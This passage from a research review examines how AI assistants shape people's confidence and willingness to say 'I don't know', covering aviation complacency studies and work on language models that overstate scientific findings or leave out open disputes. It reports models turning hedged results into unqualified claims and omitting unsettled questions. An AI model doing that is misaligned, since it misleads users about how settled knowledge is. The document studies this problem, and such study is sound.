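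The next three studies added payments for half of the participants, who gained 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and got nothing for declining to answer. In Study 2, participants also said how confident they were in each answer. Study 3 dropped that question and added a reminder of the payment rule every time. In Study 4, the AI's advice appeared automatically, as it does in many search engines.

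| Study | Judgment suspended, no AI | Judgment suspended, with AI | Correct, no AI | Correct, with AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Study 2, no money at stake | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| Study 2, money at stake | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Study 3, no money at stake | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Study 3, money at stake | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Study 4, no money at stake | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Study 4, money at stake | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

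People answered more questions with AI advice but got fewer right, so the advice must have replaced some correct answers as well as filling in blanks. The marking may have exaggerated this somewhat, because the researchers list "a car" as an acceptable answer for Monica's vehicle. A vague guess could therefore be marked right while a specific answer copied from the AI was marked wrong.

In Study 2, average confidence without money at stake was 29.6 out of 100 for people working alone and 75.9 for people with AI. More people working alone wrote "I don't know", which goes with low confidence, but this could explain only a small part of the gap. Even if everyone who declined to answer had reported zero confidence, the remaining answers from people working alone would average only about 36.

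Under the payment rule, guessing pays off on average only if the chance of being right is above 50%. In the group with both AI and money at stake, average confidence was 73.5, so by their own estimates most people were right to answer. Their mistake was being so confident. Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that AI may lower the threshold at which people feel they know enough to answer, but a large rise in confidence could also produce the same sharp drop in suspended judgment without changing the threshold. The researchers leave open whether people trust the AI, feel that committing to an answer has less of a downside, or are swayed by the AI's fluency.

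Among people with AI, money raised suspension a little, from 2% to 8% in Study 3 and from 1% to 7% in Study 4, but made no clear difference in Study 2. People also consulted the AI less when they could lose money, 4.5 times out of six instead of 5.3 in Study 3, and got more answers right. The researchers had predicted that access to AI would weaken the effect of money on suspension, but the effect was similar with and without AI. They concede that the sums were modest, and larger ones might do more.

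People working alone without money at stake suspended judgment on 17% of questions in Study 2, compared with 32% to 44% in the other studies. The researchers suspect that asking for a confidence rating encouraged people to guess. The absolute rates are therefore hard to interpret, but access to AI sharply reduced suspension of judgment in every study.

Shaw and Nave had already run experiments on what they call "cognitive surrender". They found that people who consult an AI that makes mistakes become less accurate and more confident, but they hadn't measured whether people declined to answer.

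Marcoccia and colleagues' experiments can't show how people treat open questions, because every question had an answer that anyone could find by watching the film. When participants said "I don't know", they were reporting a gap in their own knowledge. Anyone who assumed that somebody knew what Monica drives was correct, but it would be false to assume that somebody knows how anaesthetics remove consciousness. The AI also always gave an answer, so the experiments don't show what people would have done if it had replied that it didn't know, or that nobody did.

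The results also don't show how often assistants mislead people in ordinary use. The advice was deliberately wrong, and people whose model is usually right may have good reason to say "I don't know" less often. Marcoccia and colleagues note that nobody has tested whether suspension of judgment falls as far when the advice is usually correct.

In the experiments described here, researchers asked people about their own explanations, learning, scores and confidence, but did not report asking whether people thought experts had settled the question. Sloman and Rabb's results suggest that how well people think they understand something is linked to how well they think scientists understand it, but a confident AI answer could make people surer of themselves without changing their view of the field.

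### AI tools that kept overconfidence down

AI can also help people judge what they know, depending on what it gives them to do. In a master's thesis at the University of Maryland, *Effects of Artificial Intelligence Generated Study Tools on Learning and Metacomprehension*, Klopukh (2026) gave 273 undergraduates six passages on topics in the natural and social sciences. After reading each passage for five minutes, they predicted what share of test questions on it they would get right. They then spent another five minutes on each passage and predicted again. In that time, one group reread the text, another had the text next to a study guide by ChatGPT, and the third had the text next to an interactive version of the guide, with 20 blanks to fill from lists of options. Everyone then took a multiple-choice test.

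Klopukh measured overconfidence as the share of questions students predicted they would get right minus the share they got right. The figures below are her estimates in percentage points.

| How students studied | Overconfidence after first reading | Overconfidence after studying |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rereading the text | 5 | 11 |
| Text with an AI study guide | 8 | 15 |
| Text with an interactive AI study guide | 6 | 6 |

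Students in the other two groups became more overconfident after the first reading. The interactive guide prevented that rise but didn't reduce overconfidence below its earlier level. Students who used the guide did better on questions whose answers had appeared in the blanks, but no better on the test overall.

Rereading, which involves no AI, also made students more overconfident. After Klopukh adjusted for students' initial overconfidence, the ordinary AI guide was not credibly worse than rereading. Without the rereading group for comparison, researchers might have blamed the AI for an effect that rereading alone can produce.

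Filling in blanks probably helps because students notice what they can't readily answer, as people do when they try to explain how a zipper works. But the blanks only test what the guide contains. A student could correctly fill in "GABA" in a guide to anaesthesia, predict her test score perfectly, and never learn that nobody can explain how the drugs remove consciousness.

Other ways of making users do more of the work have had some success. *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides, 2026) tested four versions of an assistant on 85 participants at European universities, who used it to learn an academic concept and solve a logic puzzle. The standard chatbot gave people a strong sense of understanding but led to the least learning. A version built around self-explanation took more mental effort and brought people's perceived understanding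 closest to what they had actually learned. A version that gave guided hints led to the largest learning gains. These rankings are tentative because only about 21 people used each version. Everyone used some form of AI, so the study can't show whether the standard chatbot made people more overconfident than a textbook would have.

In an experiment by Maier and colleagues, 704 people practised fraction arithmetic and then took a test without AI. Some practised without AI, and the rest could use an AI assistant that gave a complete solution only if they asked for one. Between exercises, the researchers told some of the assistant's users how much help they had requested and what that implied for their skills, and asked them to reflect on their understanding. This feedback roughly halved the odds that people asked for a complete solution and raised the odds of a correct answer on the later test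 by about 50%. The researchers also tried awarding 10 points for a correct answer given without AI or with only general guidance, and 1 point for one given after requesting the complete solution, but found no evidence that the points changed either outcome.

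## Do people stop checking an assistant that is usually right?

Everyday assistants are right far more often than the one in the experiments with film questions, so people may stop checking their answers and miss the few that are wrong or incomplete. Researchers first studied this in aviation, where automatic systems took over tasks and left pilots to watch for failures. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) quotes a NASA manual that traces pilot complacency to "an unjustified assumption of satisfactory system state".

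Automation complacency is about how closely people monitor a machine. They show *automation bias* when they accept its recommendation instead of looking for evidence themselves. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) explains that this bias can lead to errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which they miss a problem that the machine didn't flag.

A patient who eats breakfast before a general anaesthetic because an assistant told her she could has made an error of commission. If the assistant tells her only that propofol boosts GABA, and she concludes that somebody knows how the drug removes consciousness, she has made an error of omission. Neither error proves that she was complacent, because she may have checked and found nothing.

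### Watching the dials

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) ran two classic experiments on complacency, reported in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*. Forty people used a flight simulation on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. The team's 1992 report describes what seems to be the first experiment, in which 24 adults had to keep a target centred with a joystick, move fuel between tanks, and supervise a computer that was looking after four meters, all at the same time.

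Sixteen times every ten minutes, a meter's pointer drifted away from the middle. The computer usually detected and corrected the fault within four seconds. When it missed the fault, the participant had ten seconds to spot it and press a key. The researchers told all participants that the automation wasn't completely reliable and that it was their job to catch its failures.

In the constant-reliability condition, the computer caught 14 of the 16 faults in each ten-minute block (87.5%) for half of the participants and 9 (56.25%) for the other half. In the variable-reliability condition, it switched between these two levels every ten minutes.

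The two groups' detection rates didn't differ significantly in the first ten minutes, but they did in every block after that. After the fourth block, people with variable automation were catching more than 80% of the computer's failures, while the detection rate of people with constant automation stayed low. When the researchers turned the automation off for the last 20 minutes, the people used to constant automation improved but didn't catch up. Both groups did equally well with the joystick and the fuel, so the more watchful people hadn't neglected their other work.

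Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh also tested people whose only task was to watch the meters. These people caught failures very efficiently, whether or not the automation's reliability varied. So people could see the faults, and missed them only when they had other tasks.

In the 1992 study, people whose computer missed nearly half of the faults were no more watchful than people whose computer missed an eighth, so the results don't show that people watch a machine less when it is more reliable. Parasuraman and colleagues think consistency matters, because people quickly form an opinion of a machine that always behaves the same way and then stop revising it. With so few participants, though, they could have overlooked a modest effect of reliability itself. Even the better computer was also much less reliable than a current assistant is on everyday questions. Parasuraman and colleagues suggest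 that complacency could be a problem at 99% reliability too, but they didn't test this.

*Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids* comes closer to testing a machine that is usually right. The experiment used decision aids that got worse without warning. Aids that started out 90% reliable had to deteriorate further before people reported a failure than those in the comparison condition. In both conditions, the longer people had been monitoring, the less an aid had to deteriorate before they noticed, which is mildly encouraging.

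### Attention, experts and training

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey's review of this research, explains both complacency and automation bias by how people divide their attention. People with several tasks pay more attention to the ones they must do by hand than to the automated one, which will get done anyway. Someone given a recommendation likewise pays less attention to information that might contradict it. This explanation fits the finding that people with nothing else to do watched the meters well. It probably fits most use of assistants too, because people usually ask a question while doing something else.

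Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency in experts as well as novices, and report that simple practice doesn't overcome it. Automation bias also affects both groups, whether people work alone or in teams, and they conclude that neither training nor instructions prevent it. These findings suggest that the small print under many chat windows, which tells users that the assistant can make mistakes, is unlikely to prevent it either, especially since that warning is less clear than the one participants had in the flight simulation.

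### When it makes sense not to look

In *Attention and complacency* (2000), Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected that missing a failure doesn't prove someone was complacent. A person monitoring several instruments can't look at them all at once, and it makes sense to look less often at one that rarely fails. So even someone who divides their attention perfectly will miss some failures. To show complacency, researchers have to work out how often a person should look, then show that they looked less often.

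In *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, Nasrine Bagheri and Greg Jamieson calculated the best way to divide attention in a flight simulation of this kind, and found that it was the same however reliable the automation was. If each failure stays on the screen for only ten seconds, anyone who wants to catch them all has to look about every ten seconds, whether failures are common or rare.

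When Bagheri and Jamieson applied the model to existing data, people using automation whose reliability was constant and high monitored it less efficiently than they could have. But they became more efficient over time, and they should have become less efficient if experience with the machine was making them complacent. So they may have been slow to find a good routine rather than complacent.

A similar calculation works for an assistant's answers. Checking an answer is worth the trouble if

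*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

where *p* is the chance that the answer has a serious fault, *d* is the chance that a check would find it, *L* is the harm from missing it, and *c* is the cost of checking. If 2% of answers have a serious fault, a check always finds it, and each check takes five minutes, then checking pays only when a missed fault would cost more than 250 minutes, or about four hours. That rules out checking for a pub quiz but not for a decision about surgery.

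Two people who each check one answer in ten could therefore be behaving differently. Someone who delegates well has a roughly accurate idea of how often the assistant fails, and checks more when the stakes rise or the assistant gets worse. A complacent user doesn't check more when these things happen, or believes errors are rare only because she has never looked for them. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to change the stakes or the assistant's error rate and see whether the amount of checking changes.

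Some users do seem to consider whether checking is worth the effort. In the interviews for *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is* (2026), one person described always verifying an assistant's information elsewhere, and another compared answers from several models. A third stopped using AI to find research papers because it kept inventing them, and sorting the real ones from the fakes would have taken at least as long as an ordinary search. But anyone who looks for an invented paper soon finds that it doesn't exist, so users can estimate how often an assistant invents papers far more easily than how often it leaves out a dispute.

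### One omission in fifty answers

Suppose that 1 answer in 50 leaves out an important dispute among experts, and that a user checks 1 answer in 10 at random. The chance that an answer has such an omission and she checks it is 1/50 × 1/10, or 1 in 500. If she asks ten questions a day and never misses an omission when she checks, she will find one about every seven weeks.

Over 500 answers, she makes 50 checks, and on average 49 of them find nothing. Ten of the answers have an omission, and she misses nine of them. There is a 36% chance that all 50 checks find nothing. She could easily take that as proof that the assistant leaves nothing out, but 50 clean checks would still happen about 5% of the time if 1 answer in 17 had an omission. If she then decides to check only 1 answer in 20, she will find an omission on average once in 1,000 answers.

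The user keeps learning from experience that checking wastes time, and for most answers it does. She makes a mistake only if she concludes that the answers she didn't check were complete.

These figures are generous, because they assume that a check always finds the omission. A false statement gives the reader something to look up, such as a name or a date, and it may clash with something she already knows or cause trouble when she acts on it. An omitted open question does none of this. If she looked up every sentence in the seamless answer about anaesthesia, she would find support for each one and might come away more confident. To find the gap, she would have to ask whether anyone knows how the drugs remove consciousness, and nothing in the answer would prompt her to. A second source, such as a magazine article or another chatbot, might leave out the same thing.

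People do better when they can compare the AI's text with an independent record. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* describes a Yale study in which first-year medical students used AI drafts to revise their own notes on patients. The drafts often left out important details, such as how long the patient had had symptoms, but the students generally maintained the quality of their notes. Someone asking about an unfamiliar subject has no comparable record to check against.

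Showing sources next to an answer helps with some of this. In an experiment reported in *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people used a full document, passages retrieved from it, or an explanation written by a language model to judge whether AI answers were true. The passages and the explanations both made people more efficient without making them less accurate overall. For lists and summaries, however, people were slightly less accurate with either of them than with the full document, and the explanations led people to rely more on the AI's answer. The difference in accuracy may be due to chance, but one would also expect it if passages that support an answer leave out the parts of the document that complicate it.

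According to *Trusting the Tool*, explanations reduce over-reliance when checking an answer is easy compared with doing the task oneself. Checking a date is much easier than researching its history, but checking whether an answer has left out a dispute can mean surveying the field, which is the work the user wanted the assistant to do.

### Following a chatbot's wrong answers

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, tested how readily people accept a chatbot's answers. They define *cognitive surrender* as adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny. Across three experiments, 1,372 participants each solved seven short puzzles designed to tempt people into a quick wrong answer. Participants with AI could consult a version of ChatGPT as much as they liked. On about half of the puzzles, chosen at random, the researchers had secretly instructed it to give the tempting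 wrong answer with a short justification.

In the first experiment, people opened the chat on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed its advice 93% of the time if it was right and 80% of the time if it was wrong. Their confidence averaged 77%, compared with 65% for people without AI, and was not reliably lower for those who had faced more wrong answers.

The third experiment tested whether rewarding correct answers would make people more careful. Half of the participants got 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned straight after each puzzle whether they had got it right.

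| Experiment | Correct without AI | Correct when AI was right | Correct when AI was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Third, no rewards or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Third, rewards and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

The 80% figure probably overstates how gullible people were. More than half of the answers from people working alone were also wrong, and the chatbot gave the wrong answer that the puzzles tempt people to give. Many of those who "followed" it would have given the same answer anyway, so the drop from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure of the harm the chatbot did.

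Rewards and feedback led people to reject 42% of wrong advice, up from 20%. Shaw and Nave take this as a sign that people were monitoring the AI more closely. But accuracy without AI rose by almost exactly as much, so people may just have worked harder on the puzzles. Wrong advice still lowered the accuracy of people with rewards and feedback by about 19 percentage points, compared with 12 for people without them. In the second experiment, a 30-second time limit made people less accurate but didn't clearly change how well they told good advice from bad.

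Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to a better system can be sensible. Their participants had reason to expect ChatGPT to be good at short puzzles, and most got no feedback to correct that expectation. But the assistant was wrong about half the time, so the experiments can't show what happens when an assistant is usually right. They measure the trust people already had, rather than trust built up over many good answers.

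### Checking at work

*The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 319 people who used AI at work at least once a week. Participants described 936 tasks and reported thinking critically during 59% of them. Each extra point of confidence in the AI's ability to do the task, on a five-point scale, was associated with about half the odds of reporting critical thinking. Each extra point of confidence in one's own ability was associated with about 30% higher odds. General trust in AI made no difference once the researchers accounted for confidence about the particular task.

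When participants explained why they hadn't thought critically, 83 mentioned trusting or relying on the AI, 55 said the task was trivial, and 44 lacked time. Another 58 described obstacles to checking the AI's responses, such as not knowing enough about the subject. This last group is the most worrying for open questions, because someone who knows little about a field is unlikely to know what its experts argue about.

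The survey can't show that confidence in AI causes people to check less, because people may be more confident in AI on easy tasks, where there is less to check. Its measure of critical thinking also included setting goals and rewriting prompts, so it doesn't measure checking alone. Lee and colleagues didn't grade the AI's work, so we can't tell whether the people who skipped checking were right to.

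Other surveys suggest that many people don't check AI output. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) cites one by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 66% of employees trusted AI output without checking it, and one by EY in which fewer than a third of users verified it. Neither figure shows whether people used to check more. Axios reports another reason from a March 2026 paper: service workers didn't check mainly because nobody was paying attention to the errors.

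*How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (2026) provides more direct evidence of a decline in checking, because the researchers watched people work. Participants planned tasks with a system of several language models. They said they usually verified AI output, and they often checked the system's intermediate results early on, but they checked less in the second half of the session. Average trust rose from 3.62 out of 7 before the task to 5.54 during it, although the first rating was about language models in general and the second was about this system.

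This looks like complacency, but the researchers also saw people getting tired and rushing to finish. A tired person would check less even if their trust hadn't changed. Researchers could separate complacency from fatigue by giving some people an assistant that makes frequent, obvious mistakes and seeing whether their checking falls as fast.

### What carries over from the cockpit

Shaw and Nave's experiments, like those of Marcoccia and colleagues, show that people make errors of commission with chatbots, as they do with other automation. There is some evidence that people check less as a session goes on. It is still an assumption that months of good answers make people check less, and that experts reading an assistant's prose are as complacent as experts watching instruments.

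*When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) gives two reasons to expect automation bias with language models. Fluent explanations make advice seem more credible, and an assistant writes about every subject in the same voice, so users who don't know a field have little to judge the advice by. Both are plausible reasons to look for the effect, but neither is a measurement of it.

The comparison with the flight simulation is weakest when an assistant leaves out an open question. People in the simulation missed pointers that were visibly out of place, and people who gave the meters their full attention caught them. A patient could read the seamless answer about anaesthesia with her full attention and still miss the gap, because nothing on the page looks wrong. Paying closer attention would help her much less than it helped the people watching the meters, unless the assistant also told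 her where to look.

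## Do AI answers make science look more settled than it is?

Readers are unlikely to notice a gap in knowledge that an answer hides, so a model's wording matters when it writes about science. Researchers usually study this by giving a model a scientific text and checking whether its version claims more than the original, but some ask models directly how well established a claim is. Studies of both kinds have found that models tend to overstate, though this varies a good deal with the model and the task.

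### From "was effective" to "is effective"

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, collected 4,900 summaries from ten models, including versions of ChatGPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Meta's LLaMA. Most summarized abstracts, the opening paragraphs that state a research paper's main findings. Half of the 200 abstracts came from medical journals such as *The Lancet*, and half from general science journals such as *Nature*.

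The changes the researchers looked for can be small. *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings*, Utrecht University's press release about the study, gives the example of "The treatment was effective in this study" becoming "The treatment is effective". The new sentence is about patients in general rather than the one group studied, and a reader could easily take it for something doctors have established.

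Two coders classed a text's conclusions as *generalised* if they had at least one of three features:

- a generic statement, which covers a whole category without a word such as "some" or "most" ("parental warmth is protective")
- the present tense, which detaches a result from the sample that produced it
- a recommendation, such as advice that doctors should consider a particular diet.

Another researcher, who didn't know where the texts came from, coded 100 of them and mostly agreed.

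Some summaries changed much more than the tense. One abstract reported that two specific weekly doses of the diabetes drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA 3.3's summary called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients. It omitted the doses and the 26-week period, and it called the drug safe although the abstract's conclusion hadn't mentioned safety.

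The table shows how many summaries of the 100 medical abstracts had generalised conclusions, both after a plain request for a summary and after one that told the model not to introduce inaccuracies.

| Source of the text | Plain request | Request to avoid inaccuracies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original abstracts | 20% | |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34% | 46% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 56% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
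| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41% | not tested |
| LLaMA 2 | 51% | not tested |
| LLaMA 3.3 | 89% | 93% |
| Claude 2 | 19% | not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40% | not tested |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |

Subtracting the 20% of originals that already had generalised conclusions gives the 26% to 73% that Peters and Chin-Yee report for the worst models, DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3. The 100 abstracts from general science journals are less informative because 88 already had generalised conclusions, which left the models little room to generalise further.

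Asking for accuracy made generalised conclusions more likely with every model except Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and nearly doubled the odds across all the models. Peters and Chin-Yee compare this to how trying not to think of a pink elephant makes people think of one, but they didn't test that explanation. A model could also follow the instruction and still write "is effective", because the phrase isn't obviously inaccurate. That would explain why the instruction didn't help, but not why it made generalised conclusions more likely.

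Peters and Chin-Yee conclude that newer models tend to overgeneralise more, and they recommend Claude for summarising science. The results in their table are more mixed. ChatGPT-4.5 overgeneralised less than the two GPT versions before it, while Claude's rate of overgeneralising rose from 19% to 31% to 40% over three versions. Claude 3.7 and ChatGPT-4.5 had nearly the same rate. They count only ChatGPT-4.5 as going significantly beyond the original texts, but neither model did by the stricter threshold they set for these comparisons.

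The researchers also compared AI summaries of 100 full medical articles with summaries of the same articles in NEJM Journal Watch, where medical experts write for other experts. The odds of a generalised conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the AI summaries. If 30% of the human summaries had generalised conclusions, for example, this would mean that about 68% of the AI summaries did, which is a little over twice as many rather than five times as many. The comparison included only GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek, not Claude. Journal Watch is also a demanding standard. Press officers and journalists, whose habit of dropping hedges Fahnestock described, might overgeneralise as much as the models do.

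These counts measure how often a summary goes beyond its source. Peters and Chin-Yee didn't check whether the broader claims were true, and some surely were. A summary could also count as generalised while keeping a hedge such as "may". Still, someone who asks for a summary of a study wants to know what that study found, and can't tell from "is effective" whether the evidence is one trial or many.

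### Do newer models still overstate?

*From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. It measured how sure a text sounds, not how broadly it generalises. In one example, a radiologist suggested that a lung disease might explain an enlarged space behind a patient's breastbone. Qwen3, a small model, paraphrased this to say that the disease was the cause.

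They used another model, GPT-5.4 mini, to judge whether the original or the rewritten text sounded more certain. To check its judgments, they showed 240 pairs of texts to 129 people, who often disagreed. The model's judgments matched the group's average better than a typical person's did, so the overall rates are more trustworthy than any single judgment.

The table gives the largest models' results for rewriting a scientific finding as *The New York Times* might report it and for paraphrasing a sentence from a radiology report.

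| Model | News: surer | News: less sure | Radiology: surer | Radiology: less sure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.1% | 31.0% | 16.2% | 2.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 31.7% | 24.0% | 17.4% | 10.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 49.9% | 19.6% | 15.5% | 3.1% |

The tendency Peters and Chin-Yee found in 2025 persists in most of these results, but it isn't universal. In its news versions, GPT-5.4 toned down findings twice as often as it strengthened them, while Gemini 3.5 Flash made half of the findings sound more certain. When asked only to paraphrase radiology reports, all three models erred towards certainty. Companies have since released stronger models, so the exact rates are already out of date.

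Journalists also change the certainty of findings. Belem and colleagues applied the same measure to real news reports of the findings and detected a change in 24% of them, compared with 46% to 70% for the three models above. The comparison is rough, because the journalists had other information and were not just trying to rewrite one sentence.

Five smaller models also worked with 500 whole abstracts, a task closer to Peters and Chin-Yee's. They strengthened 11% to 23% of the claims, at least three for every one they weakened. The researchers haven't yet fully checked this version of their measure against human judgments.

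These tests cast doubt on some of the practical advice from 2025. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest using a model's least random setting, which cut the odds of a generalised conclusion by 76% in their data. Belem and colleagues found that this setting changed the certainty of texts more often, mostly upwards. Explicit instructions worked better for them than a general request for accuracy had in the earlier study. When they told models to preserve the meaning, add nothing unsupported and keep the original level of certainty, the share of altered news versions fell from 64% to 42%, and increases and decreases in certainty became about equally common. That removes the bias on average, but any one summary still has a good chance of sounding too sure or not sure enough.

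Small changes can add up if models keep rewriting one another's text. When Claude Haiku 4.5 repeatedly paraphrased medical sentences, 20% were worded as more certain than the original after one round, and 40% after five. With scientific findings, most of the change came in the first round. A reader who asks an assistant about a news story that another assistant wrote from a press release may be several rounds of rewriting away from the research.

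### How laypeople, scientists and models read the same claim

The effect of the phrase "is effective" also depends on how people read it. In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) compared 192 laypeople with 240 people who had postgraduate or professional degrees, mostly in psychology or biomedicine. They also tested ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1, 50 times each. The people and the models rated one-sentence findings on five-point scales for how widely each finding applied and how credible it was. Each of the 18 findings came in three versions: a generic such as "Statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events", a past-tense version, and a version hedged with "might" or "the study suggests".

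The table shows how far each group's ratings of the generic versions were above or below those of laypeople.

| Group | How widely it applies | How credible it is |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Psychologists | −0.32 | −0.22 |
| Biomedical researchers | −0.48 | −0.24 |
| ChatGPT-5 | +0.25 | +1.05 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | +0.53 | +0.69 |

Scientists who write "statins reduce risk" may therefore mean something narrower than the public understands. Other experts, such as engineers and humanities scholars, didn't differ clearly from laypeople, which suggests that the difference depends on knowing the particular field. But each of those groups had only about 20 people, so a real difference could have gone unnoticed.

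Both models gave higher ratings than laypeople did, but Peters and colleagues had no independent measure of how far each finding generalises, so their study doesn't show whose ratings were more accurate. A great deal of evidence supports the claim about statins, and a model that has processed much of the medical literature may have better grounds for a high rating than a layperson does. DeepSeek often cited related findings or an expert consensus to justify its ratings.

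Models don't overrate evidence in every setting, either. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), models appraised research on how microbes contribute to cancer. When they disagreed with the experts about the strength of evidence, GPT-5 tended to be slightly stricter and two Gemini 2.5 models slightly more lenient.

Peters and colleagues suggest that models may write so many generics because they rate them so highly, but one of their results counts against this. They asked people and models how best to report a statistically significant, medium-sized effect. Of the people who chose a wording, only 6% picked "XYZ is an effective treatment", while 64% preferred "This study suggests that XYZ is an effective treatment". ChatGPT-5 picked the unhedged wording 52% of the time, once explaining that hedging "can dilute the message".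 But DeepSeek, which rated generics as applying even more widely than ChatGPT-5 did, picked it only twice in 50 attempts.

The wording had a modest effect. Across all groups, people and models thought past-tense findings applied less widely than generics, by about a third of a point, and found them very slightly more credible. But laypeople read past-tense findings more broadly than psychologists and biomedical researchers did. An assistant that wrote "was effective" would be more faithful to its source, but many readers would still take the result to apply to people in general.

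### Guessing how sure climate scientists are

None of these experiments tested whether models know how settled a claim is. Testing this requires claims whose settledness experts have already rated. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) provides thousands of them. Its authors label statements with low, medium, high or very high confidence, depending on the evidence and how far experts agree, which is close to rating settledness directly.

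In *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025) took 300 statements from ClimateX, a collection of 8,094 such statements, removed their labels and asked models to guess them. The best model without web search, Gemini 2.5 Pro, got 48.7% right, compared with about 25% for random guessing. People without expertise in climate science got 36.2%, but only three took part, and nobody has tested climate scientists.

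Even the 48.7% figure may overstate the model's knowledge of climate science, because a statement's wording can hint at its label. When the researchers gave OpenAI's o3 the whole list, it wrote a short program that labeled statements by their wording, such as "high" for those with "very likely" and "medium" for those with "suggest". The program got 40.7% right without any knowledge of the climate. A much smaller model that the researchers trained on other ClimateX statements got 53.7%, more than any of the large models did without search.

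Most models overestimated the IPCC's confidence in its statements, especially those it had labelled low or medium. Any imperfect guesser would do this to some extent, since the only possible mistake about a "low" statement is to guess too high. The average error over all statements is a better measure of bias. Several models still guessed too high by this measure, but the best one was close to zero. If each step from low to very high counts as one point, GPT-4o guessed 0.28 points too high on average and Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.07.

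With web search, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score rose to 89.3%. Lacombe and colleagues take this to mean that models judge confidence well once they have the right evidence. But the model may have found the original sentence and copied its label, because the IPCC's reports are online, with the label in brackets at the end of each sentence.

It wouldn't have had to find every sentence. Suppose the model finds the label for a share *f* of the statements and scores its usual 48.7% on the rest. Its total score would be

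*f* + (1 − *f*) × 0.487

which equals 0.893 when *f* is about 0.79. Finding four labels in five would account for the whole improvement, with no better judgment of the evidence at all. Lacombe and colleagues don't report blocking the IPCC's pages or checking which pages the model used. Doing either, or testing statements from a report that hasn't come out yet, would settle the matter.

Copying the label would still be useful to someone asking about the climate. If an expert body has rated how settled a claim is, an assistant should look up the rating and report it. But few fields have anything like the IPCC, and a model's score with search doesn't show how well it would judge a claim that nobody has rated.

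The researchers also varied how long Gemini 2.5 Flash could reason before answering. Its accuracy was 41.7% with no reasoning and rose to 45.0% with up to 192 tokens of reasoning (a token is a word or part of one). It fell to 35.7% at 768 tokens and returned to 41.7% at the maximum of 24,576. Overconfidence grew from 6% with no reasoning to 21% at 384 tokens. Any amount of reasoning lowered accuracy on a second set of labels, an international cancer agency's ratings of whether substances and other exposures cause cancer.

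Lacombe and colleagues conclude that longer reasoning consistently impairs calibration, but their results don't support so strong a claim. They tested one model, and its accuracy on the climate statements recovered at the longest reasoning setting. With 300 statements, each score also has a margin of error of more than five percentage points. Still, the results are a good reason not to assume that longer reasoning makes a model better at judging what is settled.

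Guessing a label is also a different task from writing an answer, so a model could correctly label a statement "low confidence" when asked and still leave the doubt out of an ordinary reply.

### Do models learn overconfidence from abstracts?

Models may learn some of this overstatement from the scientific texts in their training data. Many papers are behind paywalls, so a model may have access only to the abstract. In *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, Thelwall (2026) tested whether abstracts make stronger claims than the papers themselves. He had GPT-OSS 120B, a downloadable OpenAI model, read about 14,000 full papers from eight journals and rate from 1 to 10 how strongly each one stated its main result in the abstract, the discussion and the conclusions.

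In six of the eight journals, the claim was weakest in the discussion, where authors usually weigh the limits of their results. It was stronger in the abstract and sometimes stronger still in the conclusions. In the social science and humanities journals, the claim was about equally strong in each section. A model that has only the abstract of a chemistry paper may therefore miss doubts that the chemists expressed a few pages later.

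All eight journals belong to one publisher, MDPI, and all the ratings come from one model. Thelwall didn't compare the ratings with human ones, because he wanted to know how a model would interpret the text. His study shows that a model can read abstracts as more certain than discussions, but not that models trained on abstracts give overconfident answers. Showing that would require comparing models with and without access to full papers.

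Abstracts can't be the whole explanation, because the models in Peters and Chin-Yee's study were given the abstract and their summaries still went beyond it. The two effects could add up, with stronger claims in the abstract than in the discussion, and stronger claims still in the summary. This would resemble the gradual loss of doubt that Fleck described.

Belem and colleagues tested another possible cause, that models strengthen claims they already rate as true. They found no meaningful link between a model's rating of a claim and whether it made the claim sound more certain. Models may instead be imitating the conventions of science journalism. Both teams also suspect that training contributes by rewarding confident, helpful-sounding answers, but neither tested this.

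### Mapping a live dispute

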